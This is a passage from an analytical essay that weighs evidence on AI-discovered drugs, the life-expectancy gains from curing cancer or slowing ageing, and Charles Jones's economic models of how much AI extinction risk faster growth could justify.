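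The table lists some of the most advanced candidates, along with one early cancer drug. AI did quite different jobs in developing them.

| Candidate and disease | What AI did | Stage | Results in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped to assess and refine molecules for a known target | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69 to 71% of patients, against 11 to 13% on placebo |
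| Intismeran, melanoma | Helps to choose the tumour mutations in each patient's vaccine | Phase 3 result announced | Met its goals on recurrence and distant spread |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | Lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo (Phase 2a) |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 | Phase 3 results expected from late 2028 |
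| ISM6331, mesothelioma | Designed the molecule | Phase 1 | Tumours responded in 4 of 22 patients |

Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI's ability to develop a drug from the beginning. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein, TNIK, as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. One of the lead investigators in the drug's trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

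*AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Insilico project took 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for animal safety studies, instead of the usual three to four years. That speed seems typical of the company. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a survey in which 22 Insilico projects reached the same point in 12 to 18 months.

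The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo. The difference of about 119 mL is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease.

But the trial divided its patients into four groups of about 18. If changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 200 mL from patient to patient, the difference between two groups that small has a margin of error of about 130 mL, which is larger than the observed difference. The result justified a larger trial, but it could not establish that the drug works.

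Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks, with the decline in lung capacity as its main endpoint. If the two groups are equal in size and patients' results vary as much as before, the margin of error would fall to about 44 mL. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, and the whole study should finish by the end of that year.

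AI may have saved Insilico about two years at the start, but this trial will still take three years. If it succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that AI can find both a new target and a drug that works on it. If it fails, that will show little about AI in general, because about a third of drugs fail in Phase 3.

### The dispute over zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes signals between immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug and Takeda now owns it. In June 2026 Takeda reported results from a trial comparing it directly with deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib.

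It's less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulation. The simulation, an older technique than machine learning, uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a compound should bind. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that researchers had found the target by analysing human genetics, and that machine learning helped "polish" the structure of the pill. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

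One commentary that IntuitionLabs cites says Nimbus only built a better molecule for a target that Bristol Myers Squibb had already proved. AI did not find the target, but the target was less certain at the time than the commentary suggests. Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own drug, deucravacitinib, in 2022, two years after Nimbus identified its compound.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, the press will probably call it the first AI drug. The approval would benefit patients and show that computers can help chemists improve a molecule for a promising target. Amodei's forecast also requires AI to find the cause of a disease that nobody understands, and the approval would not be evidence that it can.

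There is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute to a drug's discovery before the drug counts as AI-discovered, so people tend to apply the label in ways that suit their interests. A company seeking investors has a reason to use it generously. If the drug later fails, the company can point out that chemists made most of the decisions. These choices change researchers' counts of AI's successes and failures.

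### A melanoma vaccine and an early cancer drug

The most advanced cancer treatment in the table is intismeran, which Moderna and Merck developed for melanoma. After surgeons remove a tumour, a laboratory reads its genes and compares them with those in the patient's healthy cells. Machine-learning software then predicts which of the tumour's mutated proteins the immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine containing instructions for pieces of those proteins, so that immune cells will attack any cancer cells left behind. Doctors give it with Keytruda, an existing drug that stops tumours from switching immune cells off.

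Merck and Moderna have announced that the Phase 3 trial met its goals, with patients living longer without a recurrence and without the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they describe it as making decisions for individual patients more than developing drugs. That distinction seems too sharp, because the targets the software picks determine what goes into each vaccine. Amodei also had this kind of treatment in mind when he wrote about fitting cancer care to the genome of each patient's tumour.

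The trial compared patients who had the vaccine and Keytruda with patients who had Keytruda alone, so it cannot show how much the machine learning contributed. That would require a comparison with vaccines whose targets were chosen by simpler rules. The patients had also already had their tumours surgically removed, so the trial does not show that the vaccine would cure people with advanced disease.

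ISM6331, another Insilico drug, is much further from approval. It blocks a family of proteins called TEAD that help some tumours grow, and it has been tested in patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is usually caused by asbestos. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in October that 40% of mesothelioma patients had responded at the highest dose, which was two patients out of five. Across all the doses that produced any responses, tumours shrank enough to count as a response in four of 22 patients, or 18%.

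These numbers are too small to estimate the response rate precisely. Two responses in five patients is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 85%, and four in 22 with a true rate of about 5 to 40%. The company could also see which dose had done best before it chose which result to headline.

Still, some of the results are promising. One patient who responded had already had five earlier treatments and another had had six. One response lasted about a year, and no patient had side effects severe enough to limit the dose. Insilico also reports that the drug "controlled" the disease in 68% of patients. This figure includes patients whose tumours only stopped growing for a while, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those tumours would have stopped anyway.

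### Candidates that companies dropped

Other AI drugs have failed or stalled. Recursion, a company that uses AI to study images of cells, shelved three drug candidates in May 2025 to cut costs after a merger. One of them was REC-994, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI discovered drugs clinical trials 2026*. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, never got beyond an early trial.

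Failures like these are normal, since most drugs fail whoever designs them. They are also hard to count fairly. A company that drops a drug to save money may be abandoning a good drug or a weak one it no longer believes in. If ten drugs finish Phase 2 and four succeed while six stop, the success rate is 40%. If the companies call three of the six business decisions and an analyst leaves them out, the rate rises to 57%, although no more patients have benefited.

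In 2024, Recursion gave low priority to using its drug REC-4881 against certain cancers. A year later, it reported positive early results for the same drug in familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the bowel with growths that can turn into cancer.

Drug companies' deals seem to reflect this uncertainty. Singh found that in several partnerships worth more than $5 billion on paper, the buyer paid only 2% upfront, with the rest depending on the drugs' progress. Eli Lilly's 2026 agreement with Insilico could be worth $2.75 billion, but the initial payment was $115 million. Ren Feng, one of Insilico's chief executives, told City News Service that companies buying an existing drug want to know whether it works and "don't care whether it was made using AI or by people".

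### Simulated trials

If AI could predict which drugs will fail, companies could avoid some of the trials that now take years. BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, uses genetic data to simulate patients who would qualify for a given trial, then tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it shared forecasts for several large trials with Reuters before the results were known. It was right about five of the first six, including the success of the melanoma vaccine and the failure of del-desiran, a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had high hopes for.

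The forecasts are much more convincing than a model that explains old results because they were made in advance. But there were only six, and tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right 11% of the time. The company also chose which forecasts to share, which could make its record look better than it is.

BioinvestGPT's one mistake was to predict success for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. The drug did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. The company behind the prediction concluded that it had got the mechanism wrong, because its model ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle. A simulation can include only the biology that its makers know about, so a real trial may be the only way to discover that they missed something important.

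BioinvestGPT has also predicted that zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases. Trial results are expected by the end of 2026. Plump disagrees and says he has "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism. These forecasts are a weak test of the model, because about 64% of drugs fail in Phase 2 anyway. A model that predicted failure for every drug would be right most of the time but useless for finding the ones worth testing. Biogen's Diana Gallagher raises a similar concern about lupus. Only two biological drugs have won approval for it, so a system that learns from past trials may predict that every new one will fail.

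Other, less ambitious uses of AI in trials have gone further. In December 2025 the FDA accepted its first AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool helps pathologists score liver tissue samples from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease. It makes the measurement of an outcome more consistent but does not replace patients.

### Breast screening

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve care comes from breast cancer screening rather than drug design. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, radiologists read some of the women's mammograms with help from AI, and pairs of radiologists read the others without it. Gommers and colleagues, who published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. At those rates, about 67 more of every 1,000 women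 with breast cancer would learn of it at screening instead of later.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, because screening missed these cancers or they grew quickly. This rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial does not show whether fewer women died, because measuring that would take a longer follow-up.

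The saving in doctors' time is clearer. AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer. A health service short of radiologists could use that time to screen more women or see patients sooner.

Few AI drug studies are nearly as large or as well designed as this one. The study also supports Javorsky's argument for making better use of existing systems, because offering this kind of screening more widely would not require waiting for superintelligence or accepting its risks.

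### Success rates across the field

One drug's results may not be representative, so several groups have tried to measure how well AI-discovered drugs do overall. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined drugs from companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90% passed Phase 1, well above historical averages of 40 to 65%. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which the paper described as normal.

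The Phase 2 figure comes from only ten trials, as Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025) point out in *2026 Healthcare Outlook*. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74%. The sample is therefore too small to show whether AI drugs do much better or much worse than others.

Wright and colleagues, who write for the investment data firm PitchBook, presented the same 40% as good news by comparing it with an industry average of 29% for 2011 to 2020. They calculated that AI could raise a drug's overall chance of approval from 7.9% to 17.7%, with nearly half of that gain coming from the assumed improvement in Phase 2. Comparing the same trials with the 35.9% average that Sertkaya and Berger found removes most of the Phase 2 advantage.

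PitchBook's explanation for the better Phase 1 results, that AI may be choosing better targets, is also doubtful. Success in Phase 1 depends more on the molecule than on whether its target causes the disease. The benefit of better targets should appear in Phase 2, where the AI drugs have no clear lead. A more plausible interpretation, given in the original analysis, is that AI is good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs.

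PYMNTS reported a more promising figure in 2026, that 45% of drugs from AI companies advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, but noted that this rests on limited clinical data. The 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how many trials it covers. A study would need about 67 completed trials to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 29% and 45%, and the 2024 analysis had only ten. The 29% also matches PitchBook's average for 2011 to 2020. If it comes from that data, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with other changes in drug development since then.

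The IQVIA Institute made a fairer comparison by setting small companies' AI programmes against non-AI programmes at companies of similar type and size, and by checking that AI had really played a part. Roland reports that 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. The AI programmes did about as well as the others in Phase 2, and too few had completed Phase 3 to compare. The sample was again small, but matching the companies removes some of the bias in the other studies.

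If the Phase 1 advantage is real and nothing else changes, AI would raise the chance of approval for drugs entering trials from 12.5% to about 15.6%. That would be worth a great deal to patients and investors, but it's far less than the tenfold improvement in Amodei's forecast. The AI drugs did no worse in Phase 2, where more of them should have failed if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase 1.

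The comparison could still overstate AI's contribution in other ways. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew, which may be easier than starting from an unexplained disease. Companies with the money and expertise to use AI may also be better at running trials. These studies all cover drugs that began development several years ago, with much weaker AI than the models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even the best current models will take years to produce results in patients.

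### Binding molecules and working drugs

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review by Andreas Bender and colleagues published in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery in August 2026, describes the evidence of clinical benefit as "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, explains its reasoning in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Public databases contain more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but companies sell only a few thousand drugs. AI can add many more such molecules without adding many drugs.

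The review also modelled possible improvements and found that raising clinical success rates, particularly around Phase 2, would help most. The averages from Sertkaya and Berger support this. Adding ten percentage points to the Phase 2 success rate would raise a drug's chance of approval from 12.5% to 16%, while adding ten points in Phase 1 or Phase 3 would raise it to about 14.5%. Success in Phase 2 depends heavily on choosing the right target, but much AI work still goes into finding molecules.

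Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, similarly says the industry is getting good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. In 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings, and each had more than 50 drugs aimed at it. If companies use AI mainly to design more drugs for such targets, patients will gain less than one would expect from the number of new molecules.

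AI can also find misleading patterns in good data. The review's supplement describes a program that looked for features common to bitter compounds and picked out parts of sugar molecules. Many of the bitter compounds in the data came from plants, which often attach sugars to their chemicals, so the sugars alone could not explain the taste. A chemist can easily spot that mistake, but a similar error in a model of Alzheimer's disease might go unnoticed until a drug had failed in hundreds of patients.

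Bender and colleagues, who do not dismiss AI for drugs, want researchers to start from the decisions that matter most, such as which drug to test in people, and then collect data that would improve those decisions. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that scientists have good models of proteins but not of patients. He also said he would not be surprised if Phase 3 results became predictable within five years.

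## How many years of life the cures would add

Cancer kills between a fifth and a quarter of people in rich countries, but curing it would add only about three years to the average life, because the other risks of old age would remain.

### Why one cure adds so little

If adult death rates double every eight years, as the Gompertz law holds, a treatment that cuts death rates at every age by a share p would make people reach any given death rate 8 × log₂(1/(1 − p)) years later. Removing a cause of 20% of deaths at every age would give a delay of about 2.6 years, so a person aged 72.6 would face the risk that a 70-year-old faces now. Halving death rates at every age would add about eight years of life. In a model like Jones's, where the death rate is the same at every age, halving it would double life expectancy.

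The rule is approximate, because the doubling time varies between populations and cancer's share of deaths falls in extreme old age. Statisticians get a better answer from life tables by taking the death rate at each age, removing the cancer deaths, and calculating a newborn's average lifespan if the remaining rates never changed. In its table for 2025, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare calculates that 25.4% of boys and 19.0% of girls born that year would eventually die of cancer. Removing cancer adds 3.07 years to life expectancy for boys and 2.66 for girls, compared with 3.4 and 2.4 by the Gompertz rule.

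Other countries' figures are similar. In *The price of curing cancer* (2021), Gandjour calculated the German gain and collected earlier estimates, including the Dutch one. The American figure comes from *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), which also put the gain from eliminating heart disease at almost four years.

| Country and year of data | Years added at birth by removing cancer |
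|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 | 3.07 (men), 2.66 (women) |
| Germany, 2014 | 3.25 |
| Netherlands, 2009 | 4.1 (men), 3.6 (women) |
| United States, 1999 to 2001 | More than 3 |

These tables assume that people saved from cancer would be as healthy as others their age. That probably overstates the gain, since many people with lung cancer have smoked, which also damages the heart.

The gain from a cure also depends on what else people die of. According to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*, removing cancer would have added about two years to the average Japanese life in 1965. By 1995 the figure for men had risen to 3.84 years. As fewer people died of strokes and other diseases, those saved from cancer would have had longer to live. The gain has since shrunk, partly because fewer people die of cancer.

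Several cures together add more than the sum of their separate gains, because a man saved from cancer can then no longer die of a heart attack the following year. Cancer, heart disease and stroke account for 45% of Japanese men's deaths. Removing them one at a time adds 3.07, 1.36 and 0.64 years, a total of 5.07, but removing all three at once adds 5.84. With all three removed, Japanese men would still live to only about 87 on average, and women to about 92. Removing 95% of deaths from every cause, at every age, would add about 35 years by the Gompertz rule, less than half of what Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of 150 requires.

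Falling cancer mortality added less than a year to life expectancy in Spain between 1980 and 2024. In *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates*, Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2026) found that it accounted for 0.62 of the 9.0 years gained by men and 0.80 of the 8.1 years gained by women, even though rising lung cancer deaths reduced women's life expectancy by 0.23 years.

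Cancer mortality among Spanish men was still rising until 1995, so the figure for the whole period understates cancer's recent contribution. The five-year figures from 2000 onwards add up to a gain of 5.5 years, of which 1.6 years, or about 30%, came from falling cancer mortality. That decline has therefore become one of the main reasons men's lives are still getting longer.

### What the average hides

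The average gain of three years would go entirely to people who would otherwise have died of cancer. Three quarters of Japanese men would die of something else anyway and would gain nothing. Dividing the gain of 3.07 years by the 25.4% who would have died of cancer gives them an average of about 12 extra years each. For women the average is about 14, and a child cured of leukaemia could gain 70.

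Older people would gain fewer years. Removing cancer adds 1.81 years for a Japanese man of 75 and about half a year for a man of 90. Gandjour allowed for this by averaging over everyone alive in Germany at their present ages, which gave 2.66 years per person, or more than 200 million years of life across a population of about 80 million.

Life expectancy also doesn't measure the surgery, chemotherapy and fear that a cure would spare people, or the grief it would spare a family that would otherwise lose a parent. Nor does it distinguish healthy years from years of illness, and someone who survives cancer at 75 might spend some of the added time with dementia. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) puts American life expectancy at 78.9 years and healthy life expectancy at 68.5.

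Scott and colleagues estimated what such years are worth from how much money people accept in return for risking their lives. In their model, a 60-year-old would pay about $286,000 for one more year of life if health kept declining as it does now, and about $571,000 for one more year's worth of good health within a life of the same length. These sums depend heavily on the model's settings, but they suggest that a treatment could be valuable even if nobody lived longer.

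Lifespans also vary around the average for reasons unrelated to new cures. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a foundation that promotes longevity research, reports that American men in the top 1% of earners lived to 87 on average in 2014, almost 15 years longer than men in the bottom 1%. That gap is about five times the gain from curing cancer. Illness lowers earnings, so money does not explain the whole gap, but some of it must come from differences in living conditions and in access to care that already exists.

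### What slower ageing would add

Slowing ageing would reduce the risk of cancer, heart disease, dementia and infections at the same time. Suppose a woman of 50 has a death rate that doubles every eight years and an even chance of reaching 85. If her death rate doubled every ten years from then on, she would have an even chance of reaching about 91. If it doubled every 16 years, she would have an even chance of reaching about 105.

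Reversing ageing could also add many years. By the same arithmetic, a woman aged 70 would have an even chance of living to 87. Giving her the death rate of a 54-year-old would raise that age to about 101, even if she then aged at the usual speed. Lives are much longer in Bostrom's model of superintelligence because people in it keep a young adult's death rate indefinitely.

The best-known estimate of how slower ageing might affect a real population is much more modest. In *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) simulated the health of Americans from the age of 51, using surveys to predict each person's illnesses, disability and medical costs every two years. They compared a 25% fall in new cancer cases and a 25% fall in new heart disease with delayed ageing, in which the risks of death, disability and the main chronic diseases fell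 by 1.25% for every year of age above 50, making them 25% lower at 70 and 50% lower at 90.

A 51-year-old in 2030 could expect to live another 35.8 years without any of these changes. Less cancer would raise this to 36.9, less heart disease to 36.6 and delayed ageing to 38.0. Most of the 2.2 years gained from delayed ageing would be healthy.

This comparison favours delayed ageing by design, because that scenario improves every major disease while the others improve only one. The gain of 2.2 years is also smaller than the life-table gain from eliminating cancer. Slowing ageing does more than curing cancer only if researchers can slow it enough, and Goldman and colleagues chose how much it slows in their scenario. They also left out the cost of the research and its chance of success.

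They valued the extra years at $7.1 trillion over five decades, counting each year in full health as $100,000. Longer lives would also add nearly $420 billion to the annual deficit in public pensions and health programmes by 2060. In their model, raising the eligibility age to 68 would more than cover this.

Scott and colleagues calculate much larger values. They estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, of which $7.9 trillion would go to people not yet born. Ten extra years would be worth $367 trillion. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit of one extra year at about 4 to 5% of national income annually in a range of countries.

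Scott and colleagues valued two extra years of life at $75 trillion, more than ten times the value Goldman and colleagues gave for 2.2 years. Most of the difference disappeared when Scott and colleagues counted only people over 50 and used the earlier study's value of life and discount on future benefits, which reduced their figure to $21 trillion. They attribute the rest to timing, because their treatment works at once and the earlier study's is phased in over 20 years. These figures don't represent money that anyone would receive, so they are more useful for comparing treatments than for setting a research budget.

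They also found that slowing ageing makes further slowing more valuable to society, because more people survive to benefit and they are healthier when they do, whereas each cure for a single disease reduces the benefit of the next cure for that disease. This finding may matter more than the totals.

Scott and colleagues' only example of an actual drug, the cheap diabetes pill metformin, is weak. They based it on a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, with an average age of 75, some of whom took metformin. By the paper's definitions, five years of treatment would cut new cancers to about a third of the usual rate, which would be surprising for a drug that millions of people already take. The study did not assign treatment at random, so the men on metformin may have been healthier to begin with. Scott and colleagues warn that the effect may be much smaller in people without diabetes, and that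 readers should scale down the gains to match.

All these estimates also assume that the illnesses that become more common with age share one underlying process, and that medicine could change it. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (2026) makes a similar case for targeting these illnesses, but acknowledges that their rise with age does not prove either assumption. If ageing turns out to be many kinds of damage that happen to build up together, slowing it might take many separate treatments.

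### Whether much longer lives are plausible

In October 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher who had helped write the 2013 simulation, and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They defined radical life extension as a continued rise in life expectancy of about three years every decade, as rich countries saw for much of the 20th century. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest lives, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that the gains slowed everywhere except Hong Kong and South Korea. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

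*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% lower mortality, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% lower mortality. The men's figure fits the Gompertz rule. The women's figure looks too high, since eliminating cancer, which causes 19% of Japanese women's deaths, adds 2.66 years.

That discrepancy does not change the main finding, which is about the past. Olshansky predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. Japanese women have since passed that age, with a life expectancy of 87.33 in 2025, compared with 81.35 for Japanese men, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

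People who expect rejuvenation mostly accept his data. Aubrey de Grey, who has campaigned for more than two decades for research to defeat ageing, agrees that lives will not lengthen by much more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. He objects that the title calls such breakthroughs implausible and that the paper gives no grounds for that claim. This is a fair criticism of the title, but the paper says that its limits "are not brick walls" and that radical extension is implausible unless medicine can slow biological ageing.

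William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, makes a similar point in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Nobody was using treatments meant to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years cannot show whether such treatments would work. He worries that the paper will discourage funding for them. The trend is good evidence about what medicine can achieve by treating diseases one at a time, but weak evidence about Amodei's forecast, which depends on a new kind of treatment.

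Demographers have also been wrong about limits to life expectancy before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026), many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, shortly before a revolution in heart medicine. The paper also reports that life expectancy is still rising in the longest-lived regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. But the revolution in heart medicine added years by treating another disease, so it doesn't show that anyone can slow ageing.

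de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that even a modest success could lead to lives of no fixed length. If treatments gave people an extra 20 or 30 years, they would live to see better treatments, and so on. For this to continue, medicine would have to add roughly a year of remaining life every year. Life expectancy in Japan rose by 0.25 years for men and 0.20 for women in 2025, so progress would have to be four or five times as fast, and among old people in particular. Amodei's hope that people who reach 150 could go on to live as long as they like relies on the same reasoning.

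In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both agreed that Austad could win only if there was a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century. The longest confirmed life so far is Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years.

### Treatments for ageing in mice and in people

Researchers have extended the lives of many animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) describes how silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Mair notes that worms, flies and mice live longer when they eat 20 or 30% fewer calories, and develop cancer and heart disease later. Nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people enough to lengthen their lives.

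| Approach | In animals | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Eating less | Longer lives in worms, flies and mice | No definitive results |
| Rapamycin, a transplant drug | Longer lives in mice, even when started late | Small trials, with no evidence on lifespan |
| Metformin | Little effect on lifespan in mice | Less disease in some studies of diabetics, but no proof that it slows ageing |
| Clearing worn-out cells | Better health in mice | A large early hope, for arthritis of the knee, failed in 2020 |
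| Partial reprogramming | Some sight restored in mice | Early safety testing in the eye |

Partial reprogramming is the most ambitious of these. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A body cannot survive if all its cells lose their specialised functions, so researchers switch on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping to make cells younger without changing their type. In 2020 a team led by David Sinclair, who co-wrote the economic study, used three of the genes to restore some vision in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves.

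Other experiments have extended the remaining lives of old animals, but a large increase in remaining life can be a small increase in total lifespan. If a 124-week-old mouse has ten weeks left, doubling that time makes its whole life only about 7% longer.

In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, to test the three genes in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety. Improved sight would be a remarkable result, but it would be evidence about only one tissue, and an eye is much easier to treat than a whole body. Too much reprogramming can also cause tumours. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, doubts that anyone can reprogramme cells throughout the body without serious side effects.

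Drugs are easier to test because doctors already know their risks. In one trial, healthy older people took rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. A planned metformin trial, TAME, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age at once. It could provide much better evidence than the study of diabetic men.

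Most longevity treatments are still in early trials, according to an industry analysis cited by Shimabukuro, an editor who reviewed Amodei's forecasts in June 2026 with help from ChatGPT. According to the same analysis, the FDA does not recognise ageing as a condition it can approve drugs for, and a drug taken by healthy people for decades would need unusually strong proof of safety. Companies therefore usually begin with a particular disease, as Life Biosciences has done.

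AI's clearest contribution so far is in the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences used a specialised model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins. The new versions raised signs of reprogramming more than fiftyfold in human cells in a dish. That could make the process faster and more reliable, but pushing cells harder towards the embryonic state does not by itself make old tissue young safely. Researchers have also used AI to find compounds that kill worn-out cells in laboratory tests. Kimmel's company, NewLimit, uses AI to choose which combinations of genes to try next.

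AI might save the most time with biological clocks. A clock estimates a person's age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA, which change fairly regularly over a lifetime. Steve Horvath built a well-known one in 2013 by using a statistical program to pick 353 sites on the genome that together predicted age. Newer clocks use machine learning to predict illness or death. A reliable clock could be the biomarker of ageing that Amodei hopes for.

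So far the results are hard to interpret. In a 2019 study, nine men took growth hormone, another hormone and metformin for a year, after which ageing clocks put them at about two and a half years younger than expected. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the men will live any longer.

AFAR, an American charity that funds ageing research, is working to develop better markers of this kind as part of a federal programme. If metformin works, TAME could also help test them by showing whether the people whose clocks slowed the most were also the ones who stayed well.

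## How much extinction risk longer lives could justify

The economist Charles Jones has built the best-known models of how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits AI might bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first considers an AI that only makes people richer, then one that also lengthens their lives. He made up the yearly risks in the first model, and he uses both models to show which assumptions matter, not to decide whether AI development should stop.

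### An AI that only makes people richer

In the first model, AI raises economic growth to g = 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year it runs, it also has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, to run it. By the end, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, with no further growth afterwards.

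Comparing the growth with the risk requires a price for a year of life. Americans typically value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c), because it depends on how much people consume. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by g, but the extinction risk δ causes an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c), so society should stop when v(c) = g/δ.

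If δ is 1%, the AI should run until v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. If today's consumption is set to 1, v(c) is 6 + ln(c), so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

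When γ is 2, the value of living for a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The ratio v(c) is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so the AI runs for only four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the AI should never run at any of these levels of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, the best policy therefore changes from running the AI for 40 years to never running it when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

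Poorer people have more to gain. With γ at 2, the ratio is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so that person would want to run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than most people.

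In the first model, all growth comes from AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and that the risk is spread over time. At a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1. When γ is 2 or 3, the AI should never run.

Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people better off only if γ is close to 1 and either they discount the future little or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the other cases, losing half a year of very fast growth outweighs the added safety. Houlden later found a coding error in a separate calculation of the best pause length, and correcting it made pausing worthwhile in more cases. These calculations leave out patients who would die waiting for a cure, because the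 only benefit of AI they include is wealth.

### An AI that also halves death rates

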